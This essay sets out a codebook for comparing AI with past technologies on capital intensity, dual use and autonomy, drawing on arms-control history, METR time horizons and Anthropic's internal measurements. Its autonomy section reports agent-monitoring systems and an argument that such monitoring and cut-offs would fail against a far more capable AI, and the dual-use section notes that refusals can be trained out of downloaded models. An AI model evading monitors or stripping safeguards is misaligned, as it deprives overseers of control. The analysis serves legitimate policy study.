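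Comparing shares of the economy is fairer than setting the whole AI industry's spending against the cost of a single historical project, as popular comparisons often do. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion, nearly six times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and that NASA's peak share, 0.8% for the whole agency, would be about $244 billion. The four companies expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. A US government AI project at the Manhattan Project's peak share would therefore spend about a sixth as much as these companies, enough for three one-gigawatt campuses a year.

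The companies' totals include some spending unrelated to AI and some outside the United States. Amazon invested $79 billion in the quarter, $51 billion of it in its cloud-computing business.

### Investment and growth are different measures

Furman's analysis contains three percentages that a scorer could confuse. Total US investment in data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP. Some of that would have happened without the AI boom, so Furman subtracts the 2015–2022 trend, which leaves 1.3%. But a simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model suggests that this extra investment has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

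The effect on GDP is so small because companies import most of the equipment. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which add to investment but not to US output. The rise in AI companies' share prices has encouraged people to spend more, and the effect on GDP is about 0.6% when that spending is included. Neither estimate includes productivity gains from using AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to US growth in 2025 once they allowed for imports.

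The 0.3% is useful for forecasting the US economy but not for scoring AI's capital intensity, because an imported chip costs the buyer as much as one made in Arizona. The 1.3% is a better measure of what the AI boom has added, though it is still rough. Epoch AI, which uses a similar method, warns that growth above the trend may include spending on ordinary office computers, or may understate AI spending if companies are cutting back on other equipment.

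According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, American investment in railways averaged 2.4% of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890. Electrification averaged 1.1% from 1905 to 1925, and telecommunications, including fibre-optic cables, averaged 0.8% from 1996 to 2003. The September draft projects an average of 3.63% for AI from 2025 to 2032, which would exceed all three. That projection depends on companies finishing a huge number of planned data centres, and the March draft had put it at 2.8%, so a scorer should give more weight to what companies have already spent.

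### What a high score should predict

Capital intensity is worth scoring mainly because high costs should limit how many countries and companies build a technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed this idea in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on the financial and organisational demands it places on adopters. The financial demand depends on how much each unit costs and whether adopters can draw on commercial technology or have to pay for purely military development. The organisational demand depends on how far an armed force has to change its structure, training and habits.

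Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and a lot of reorganisation, and few navies have operated them well. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a group to reorganise around it, so some established militant groups never took it up while newer ones did. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation than carriers, so the theory predicts that money will be the main obstacle to getting them.

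The nuclear record supports this only in part. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being poor, and many rich countries that could have built them chose not to. A high cost rules out some builders, but a determined government can still pay it. Cost is also a limited guide to who can make chips. A chip plant costs about half as much as a large AI campus, yet fewer companies can make leading-edge chips than can train a capable AI model, because the skills take decades to build up.

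High cost also makes a technology dependent on whoever is paying. The US government was the only customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, and spending on each fell quickly after its peak. Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA asked for no Apollo money in its 1974 budget. AI companies sell to the public and to other firms, so their funding does not depend on one government's priorities, but it does depend on investors' confidence. Over the past year, the free cash flow of the four biggest spenders (operating cash left after capital spending) fell by 70% to $62 billion. Companies are relying more on leases, loans and outside partners, and a loss of confidence could slow AI development even if the technology were still improving. Furman's simulation suggests that the wider economy would cope, with US growth falling by about half a percentage point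 in the following year if both the building boom and the AI stock gains disappeared.

### Rising budgets and free models

Horowitz's theory gives two different predictions for AI because building the best model is getting more expensive while matching an older one is getting cheaper.

Capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that this spending was growing by about 70% a year, while the companies' cash from operations was growing by 23%. Fitzgerald thinks four companies alone could spend a trillion dollars in 2027. On this evidence, the theory predicts that very few companies will stay at the frontier, and that nearly all of them will be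 in the United States or China.

But the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of running models falls by a factor of 50 to 200 a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks and is unlikely to stay that high, so it is a poor basis for a long forecast. Even so, Meta told investors it expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

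Downloadable weights lower the barrier further, because other people can run and adapt a released model without paying for its training. They still need hardware, but much less of it. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that the equipment for a rack of 72 advanced chips, which is enough to run a very large model, costs about $4.8 million. A medium-sized company could afford that, and smaller firms can rent chips by the hour or use a model that fits on a laptop. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that first took billions of dollars to develop can be free to download within a year, including for people who want to misuse it.

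Open weights are a less secure way to get access to AI than they appear, because somebody still has to pay for the training. A company that gives away its models today can keep the next one to itself, and everyone who relied on its releases would then fall further behind. For now, though, open weights weaken the case for treating AI as something only a few rich organisations can have.

The weight to put on the frontier depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. If AI changes the economy gradually, a country using last year's models loses little, so the low cost of following matters more. If the leading models can greatly speed up the development of their successors, a short lead could grow into a large one, and the cost of being first matters more. People who disagree about AI's likely path can therefore score the same budgets differently.

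### Computing power and uranium

People who want governments to control AI through its hardware often compare computing power with uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to the comparison. The paper argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold, and inspectors can measure their computing power. A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the supply of the machines that print the finest circuits.

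Uranium enrichment is similar in that it needs large plants and special equipment and yields a product inspectors can weigh. The Manhattan Project's spending fits the comparison well, since Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for more than four fifths of it.

Sastry and colleagues also list ways in which control of computing power could fail, most of which involve differences between chips and uranium. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing needed for a given ability. The uranium needed for a bomb depends much more on physics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a fixed threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some specialised AI models could also be dangerous despite needing little computing power. Monitoring computing is more intrusive than monitoring uranium, because people use computers for private and commercial work unrelated to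 dangerous AI. The paper therefore recommends excluding small-scale computing from controls.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a trained model is easy to share. Every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but copying a model costs almost nothing. Controls on chips can limit who trains the next leading model and how many copies someone can run at once, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues also concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs an unusual amount of computing power, biases them towards finding computing power important. The uranium comparison therefore supports a high capital-intensity score for building a frontier model, but only weakly supports one for using AI.

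### The scores

The codebook should score entry cost, because it is the measure most closely tied to the number of builders. The intermediate scores are 1 for a technology that a university laboratory or small company can afford to build, 2 for one that requires a large company, and 3 for one that requires a very large company or a national government.

| Technology | Capital intensity | Main reason |
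|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3 | Needs power stations and a grid, which took about 1.1% of US GDP a year for two decades |
| Internet | 2 | Is expensive in total, but thousands of separate networks shared the cost |
| Nuclear technology | 4 | Needs reactors or enrichment plants, along with the industry to support them |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | A university laboratory can afford much of the work |
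| Encryption | 0 | One skilled programmer can write a strong program |
| AI (normal-technology scores) | 3 | Costs billions to build, but followers can match older models for much less |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | Only a few companies and states can keep up with the leaders' budgets |
| AI (if cost of use is what counts) | 1 | A small company can rent a leading model or run an open-weight one |

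The 4 for nuclear technology is the most debatable of the historical scores. It is based on the cost of the first bombs and of a full nuclear industry. A scorer thinking of North Korea's small arsenal could reasonably choose 3, the same score as electricity.

If AI scores 3 for capital intensity, it matches electricity in the table and is one point from the internet and nuclear technology. If it scores 4, it matches nuclear technology and is one point from electricity. If it scores 1, it matches genetic engineering and is one point from the internet and encryption, but that score compares the cost of using AI with the cost of building the other technologies. A scorer who counts the cost of use for AI has to count it for every technology, and electricity and the internet would then also fall to about 1.

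## Scoring dual use against chemistry, biotechnology and cryptography

Almost every technology is dual use, so a yes-or-no score does little to show which past technology AI most resembles. All five comparison cases would get a "yes" today, including genetic engineering, which Vermeer scored "no" as of 1975.

The dual-use score should measure how hard a technology's peaceful uses are to separate from its military ones, because even a cannon has a peaceful use. Avalanche crews fire old army guns at mountainsides to bring down snow before it buries a road. But one gun at a fixed post with a small stock of shells is easy to tell apart from an artillery unit, so a government could give up the unit and keep the gun. A vaccine factory is a harder case because much of its equipment could also produce a biological weapon.

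### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), replaces the yes-or-no label with two measures. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether they are made or deployed differently, and how fast one could be converted into the other. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships by their guns and armour. Military and civilian biotechnology are very hard to tell apart, partly because the dangerous material is microscopic.

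Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors may learn about more than what they were sent to check. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about weapons that no treaty covers, whereas one at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would pass industrial nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, but they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

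Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to be hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to distinguish and the technology is highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone". In that case, governments would need close inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections would reveal too much other information.

### Twenty-four weapons technologies

In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe describe testing the idea on every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry weapons, since about 1760. They took candidates from existing lists, such as the US government's lists of critical technologies, and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to need two entries, for a total of 29 entries.

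Under their codebook, the coder defines the technology, writes its timeline and divides the timeline into periods if the technology changed. The coder then weighs the four features of distinguishability and rates it "high" or "low". The coder scores integration separately for military and civilian use, based on the variety of uses and the cost of each unit. After recording any attempts at arms control, the coder checks whether a different definition of the technology would have changed the scores. Anyone scoring AI should include this last check, because the scores depend heavily on the unit of analysis.

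| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery, 1897–2020 | High | High | Low | Agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Nuclear technology, 1945–2020 | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals, 1850–2020 | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without verification |
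| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | Low | High | High | None |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | Low | High | High | None |

The distinguishability of military and civilian uses can rise or fall over time. In the early 1960s American intelligence struggled to tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the two were easy to tell apart. Peaceful and hostile uses of satellites became harder to distinguish, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

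Five of the 29 entries fall in the dead zone, and of those only biotechnology has a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 entries strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This support is weaker than it seems, because the scores alone could not have predicted which of the chemical and biotechnology treaties would include inspections. The two technologies have identical scores, but Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals in a group where they expected treaties to be possible. They decided this after studying whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each negotiation.

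The dataset has no entry for AI, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software. Armed forces and businesses will also use AI for so many things that neither will want inspectors to examine it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to regulate how people use AI rather than who may have it, although governments could then respond only after the harm has occurred.

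The dataset's closest entry to AI is cyber weapons, which include malicious software and network attacks. Security firms use many of the same tools to test their clients' defences, so having such tools proves very little. AI also resembles some technologies that the dataset leaves out because they aren't weapons in themselves. In a quick illustration, the appendix rates semiconductors, high-performance computers and electricity as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. It also describes how inspectors tried to disarm German industry after the First World War, with orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war. Many machines could do both jobs, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

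### Turning two measures into one score

Integration overlaps with generality because Vaynman and Volpe adapted it from research on general-purpose technologies, so adding it to the score unchanged would count some differences twice. To reduce the overlap, the codebook can limit integration to cases where it determines whether inspectors could get close enough to tell the uses apart.

| Score | Rule | Example |
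|---|---|---|
| 0 | The uses look different from a distance | Battleships and cargo ships |
| 1 | The uses differ but share parts or factories | Cruise missiles and civilian aircraft |
| 2 | The uses look alike from outside, but inspectors can separate them and governments let them in | Industrial chemicals and chemical weapons |
| 3 | The same thing serves both, but many harmful uses need something else that governments can control | Electricity in homes and in weapons factories |
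| 4 | The same thing serves both, and separating the uses often means knowing what the user intends | A program that encrypts messages |

### Chemistry and the ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans chemicals by purpose and also lists specific substances. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Inspectors use three lists to know what to look for. The first covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. The second covers chemicals with legitimate uses in small quantities, and the third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

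The lists would not be enough alone. Vaynman and Volpe give chlorine as an example of a chemical on the third list, but it is on none of them, even though armies used it in the First World War. Using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty, because the treaty bans chemicals according to their purpose. The same rule covered the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, a year before governments added that family of agents to the lists.

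Agreement on inspections took longer. Negotiations began in 1980, but the Soviet Union did not accept mandatory on-site inspections until 1987. Governments and companies still worried about exposing secrets at thousands of chemical plants, so negotiators let the inspected side lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Inspections were also easier to accept because the industry was used to visits from its own regulators, and its technology was mature enough that competitors had little to learn from it.

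Like chemistry, AI has a few especially harmful uses among a great many ordinary ones. Governments can ban the harmful uses and list the tools that serve them. China has begun to do this. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (Reuters, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules from October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software. They would restrict but not ban tools that use AI to find security flaws, since defenders need them too. These two levels of control resemble the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

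But misuse of AI is harder to identify than a chemical weapon. A laboratory can test a sample for sarin and measure the amount, whereas a request to find the flaws in a program may be worded identically by the program's owner and by a thief. Quantity is also less informative for AI, because a company usually has an innocent reason to run thousands of copies of a model, while a factory has none for holding tonnes of a nerve agent.

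### Biotechnology and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no body to verify compliance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that one fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Scientists who want to protect people from a pathogen have to grow and study it, as a weapons programme would, so even an inspector inside the laboratory might not be able to tell the two apart.

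The negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted the intrusive inspections it required. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, which it thought had little military value, and it assumed that the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat. But the Soviet Union invested heavily in a secret programme. Governments later tried to add a verification protocol but failed in the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies had opposed inspections because they were competing to make discoveries and had valuable secrets to protect. Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls also played a part, so the technology alone does not explain the failure.

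AI has the same mixture of uses inside one facility. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how a company organises its most valuable work. In this respect AI companies are closer to the biotechnology firms of the 1990s than to the chemical industry, because their methods are new and a rival could gain a lot from seeing them. Security researchers also need to practise attacks to build defences, just as biologists need to grow pathogens.

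The comparison is weaker for training than for use. Large training runs are hard to hide, so Daley places training clusters between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where a fermenter is much easier to conceal. After training, however, monitoring the cluster reveals little about how people use the model.

### Cryptography and the weaker export version

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The same program can protect a bank transfer, a dissident or a terrorist. If a government could read the messages to tell these uses apart, the encryption would no longer serve its purpose.

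The US government nevertheless tried to separate the uses through export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The controls applied to software but not to printed books, so a reader abroad could legally scan the pages and rebuild the program.

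Officials also allowed companies to export weaker encryption. In the 1990s, makers of web browsers offered a strong version to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to most foreigners. A shorter key leaves fewer possibilities to try, and in 1995 a French researcher used ordinary workstations to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days. Foreign customers had good reason to want stronger encryption, and companies outside the United States could sell it to them. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

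The controls failed because the good and bad uses could not be separated and because the software cost almost nothing to copy. AI models with published weights are just as easy to copy, but their uses can be partly separated. An encryption program treats every message alike, whereas an AI developer can watch for suspicious requests on its own servers, and a model can refuse some of them. Anyone running a downloaded copy avoids the monitoring and can often remove the refusals with further training.

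Phil Zimmermann could write a strong encryption program alone, but only a large organisation can train a leading AI model. Governments and companies therefore have a chance to remove a model's dangerous abilities before it is published, if those abilities can be removed.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that its model became better at exploiting security flaws as general training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for succeeding. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming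 tasks.

It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, and each version had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

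The figures for the predecessor, Kimi K3, and the rival come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing hacking skills increased the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised its score about 57 points above Kimi K3's, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

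This is good evidence that deleting data does little to separate a harmful skill from a closely related ordinary one. Finding a security flaw takes much the same understanding of software as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep that understanding. The released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A developer willing to give up more programming ability could presumably have cut the hacking score further, but this would have made the model less useful to legitimate users too, much as shorter keys made encryption easier to break for everyone who relied on it.

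Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing a model better at hacking than the best ones already available, not to make the model harmless. It argued that open models help organisations secure old software that few people check. The UK AI Security Institute is more worried. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes it describing the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

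A test of one skill is not enough to score AI on dual use. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous may be easier to remove than hacking skills, since most users never need it and it overlaps less with everyday work. Scorers should look for the same comparison in other fields, between a model trained on the dangerous material and a version trained without it.

### The scores

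| Technology | Dual use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3 | The same current serves homes and weapons factories, but governments can control the weapons |
| Internet | 3 | The same network carries everything, but authorities can remove some harmful sites and services |
| Nuclear technology | 2 | Fuel plants can also make bomb material, but inspectors can check them |
| Genetic engineering | 4 | The same equipment and methods serve medicine, defence and weapons |
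| Encryption | 4 | The same program protects every user, whatever the purpose |
| AI (normal-technology scores) | 3 | The same model serves both, but many harmful uses need materials, access or money that others can control |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | Harmful skill comes with general ability, and capable systems need less outside help to use it |

Nuclear technology scores 2 only because the score counts integration as well as distinguishability. Vaynman and Volpe rate its distinguishability as low, like that of biotechnology, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. On distinguishability alone, nuclear technology would score 3 or 4, the same as AI on one of the two views.

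A scorer who gives more weight to controls on dangerous pathogens could lower genetic engineering to 3. Someone could also object to the 4 for encryption, because the appendix rates "communication" as easy to distinguish. That rating suits military command systems, which armed forces often build separately, better than it suits encryption. The US government has approved AES, the published cipher that websites use to protect card payments, for top-secret information.

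If AI scores 3 for dual use, it matches electricity and the internet and differs by one point from genetic engineering, encryption and nuclear technology. If it scores 4, it matches genetic engineering and encryption, and differs by one point from electricity and the internet and by two from nuclear technology.

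## Scoring autonomy

The higher of AI's two dual-use scores assumes that capable systems will need less help from people, which is partly a claim about autonomy. Autonomy is hard to score as a single quality. An autopilot can fly for hours under a pilot's supervision, and a bacterium can reproduce but can't plan. The codebook should therefore include separate questions on how long a system works without help, who approves its actions, whether it chooses intermediate goals, whether it can reproduce and whether it can improve its successors.

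These five parts give a score from 0 to 4. The first two together count for one point, because a system that needs a person's approval for every action can't work alone for long.

| Point | A technology earns it if |
|---|---|
| Independence | It acts for days or longer without help and without anyone approving each action |
| Intermediate goals | It plans its own steps towards a larger goal |
| Reproduction | It can make working copies of itself |
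| Improvement | It can design or train a better successor without people leading the work |

Ordinary automation gets no points under these rules. For example, the circuit breakers on a power grid trip by themselves, but the grid still needs staff around the clock. Autonomy also passes the check for overlap with generality, since a sea mine acts alone but does only one thing, while electricity has many uses but doesn't act alone.

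### An older scale for automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a widely used ten-level scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first and the person may find out afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

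They also divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level of autonomy. A modern airliner can land itself in fog, which is a high level for acting, but the crew still decides which airport to use.

The scale describes approval well, but it doesn't cover systems that reproduce themselves or improve their successors, because no cockpit system did either. It also suits machines with a fixed set of functions, but a coding agent may ask permission before deleting a file and then make hundreds of smaller changes without asking, so no single level describes it.

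### Autopilots, mines, worms and toads

Some older technologies, and some animals that people have released, did act without supervision.

| Precedent | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | None, because the crew sets the course and can take over | 0 |
| Sea mine | Independence | 1 |
| Computer worm | Independence and reproduction | 2 |
| Released animal, such as the cane toad | Independence and reproduction | 2 |

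A contact mine can wait for years and then sink a ship without anyone deciding that it should. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It was supposed to spread quietly, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm did no planning of its own, which shows that a technology can get badly out of control without earning the point for intermediate goals.

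Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across the north of the country. Toads at the front of the invasion evolved longer legs and spread faster. A lenient scorer might count this change as improvement, even though it was not designed.

Engineered organisms can spread too. In 2003, pollen from an Oregon trial of herbicide-resistant golf-course grass fertilised other plants up to 21 kilometres away. Genetic engineering as a whole gets the point for reproduction but not the one for independence, because most engineered organisms are crops and laboratory microbes that would do badly without people.

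### What METR's task lengths measure

The best-known evidence on AI's autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

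The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can act alone, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would. A long horizon is therefore only weak evidence for independence. It is fairly good evidence for the intermediate-goals point, since debugging a complex system means working out what to try next.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, from March 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate is 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably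 measure horizons above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

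The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

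METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam puts the leading horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, at the stricter standard of 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Part of the gap may not be real, since some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but it is too large to ignore. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work and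 found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Figures from real work matter more for scoring autonomy. An agent that fails one time in five needs a person to check everything it does, unless a computer can do the checking.

### How much of its own research AI leads

Autonomy may rise first in AI research, because much of it is programming, which computers can often check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company tracks AI's share of its research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise.

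IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's autonomy in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how each type of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned each type a level of autonomy. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

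Claude's assessments of Claude may be too generous, but this bias probably affected both months, so the rise is better evidence than the level. Leading a quarter of the work under supervision does not earn the improvement point, but another six months of similar growth might.

According to Anthropic's figures, other software approves most of Claude's actions. In August an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

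METR has examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

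Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person still made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division may be shifting. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

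### Whether deployers will keep control

A capable system need not be autonomous, because whoever deploys it can restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect people to stay in control and think that market forces will help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They think a company can keep control without having a person approve everything, by auditing a system before using it, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, giving it access only to what it needs and installing automatic cut-offs.

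Governments have limited a machine's autonomy before. A Hague Convention of 1907 required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Navies still laid hundreds of thousands of mines in the two world wars.

The AI Futures Project expects competition to increase autonomy regardless of what most deployers prefer. AI companies face little regulation and gain the most from letting models do research. The group accepts that monitoring and cut-offs are useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against a far more capable system, much as a good password fails against a determined intelligence agency.

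Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this argument. They write that human approval of every action usually becomes a rubber stamp or gets "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They also exclude military AI, where the pressure to act faster than an enemy could be strongest. They admit that market forces did not make social media companies careful, because it is hard to prove what harm a feed has done. Harm from flawed AI research is likewise harder to prove than harm from a car crash, so the record of self-driving cars is weak evidence about AI laboratories.

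Both sides expect step-by-step approval to become less common, but they disagree about whether monitoring can replace it. The codebook should score the autonomy that deployers permit and record what the system could do in a separate note. Otherwise one scorer will rate the model's capabilities while another rates the rules around it.

### Why autonomy barely affects the ranking

Suppose all five comparison cases scored 0 for autonomy and AI scored 4. AI's distance from every case would grow by four points. If electricity had been five points away and encryption seven, they would now be nine and eleven points away, and electricity would still be nearer by two. If AI scored 1 instead, the distances would be six and eight, and the gap would still be two. Doubling the weight of autonomy wouldn't change the gap either, because it would double the amount added to every distance.

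The ranking would stay the same even if autonomy were the most important attribute. But scoring autonomy can show how poor the best match is. Four points is a sixth of the largest possible distance, so a forecaster should report the distance as well as the name of the nearest case.

### Adding organisms and organisations

One remedy is to add cases that vary in autonomy, such as introduced species and large organisations. Forecasters have drawn base rates from both. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, is an example of an organisation that grew beyond its supervisors' control. Letters between London and India took months, so the company's agents made their own decisions, and over time they raised armies and came to rule much of the country.

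A trading company that acted independently of its directors could score 3 or 4 on autonomy, within a point of transformative AI. But it would still consist of people, so it would not be independent of humans in general. The other attributes also fit trading companies and cane toads badly. Nobody built the cane toad, so it has no capital cost, and an inspector could not separate a trading company's ordinary uses from its military ones.

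The choice of organisation matters as well. Most companies never conquer territory, so a scorer who picks the East India Company is selecting a case by its outcome. It is safer to limit the main comparison to technologies and treat organisms and organisations as a separate check. A more modest addition would be computer worms, which are a technology and score 2.

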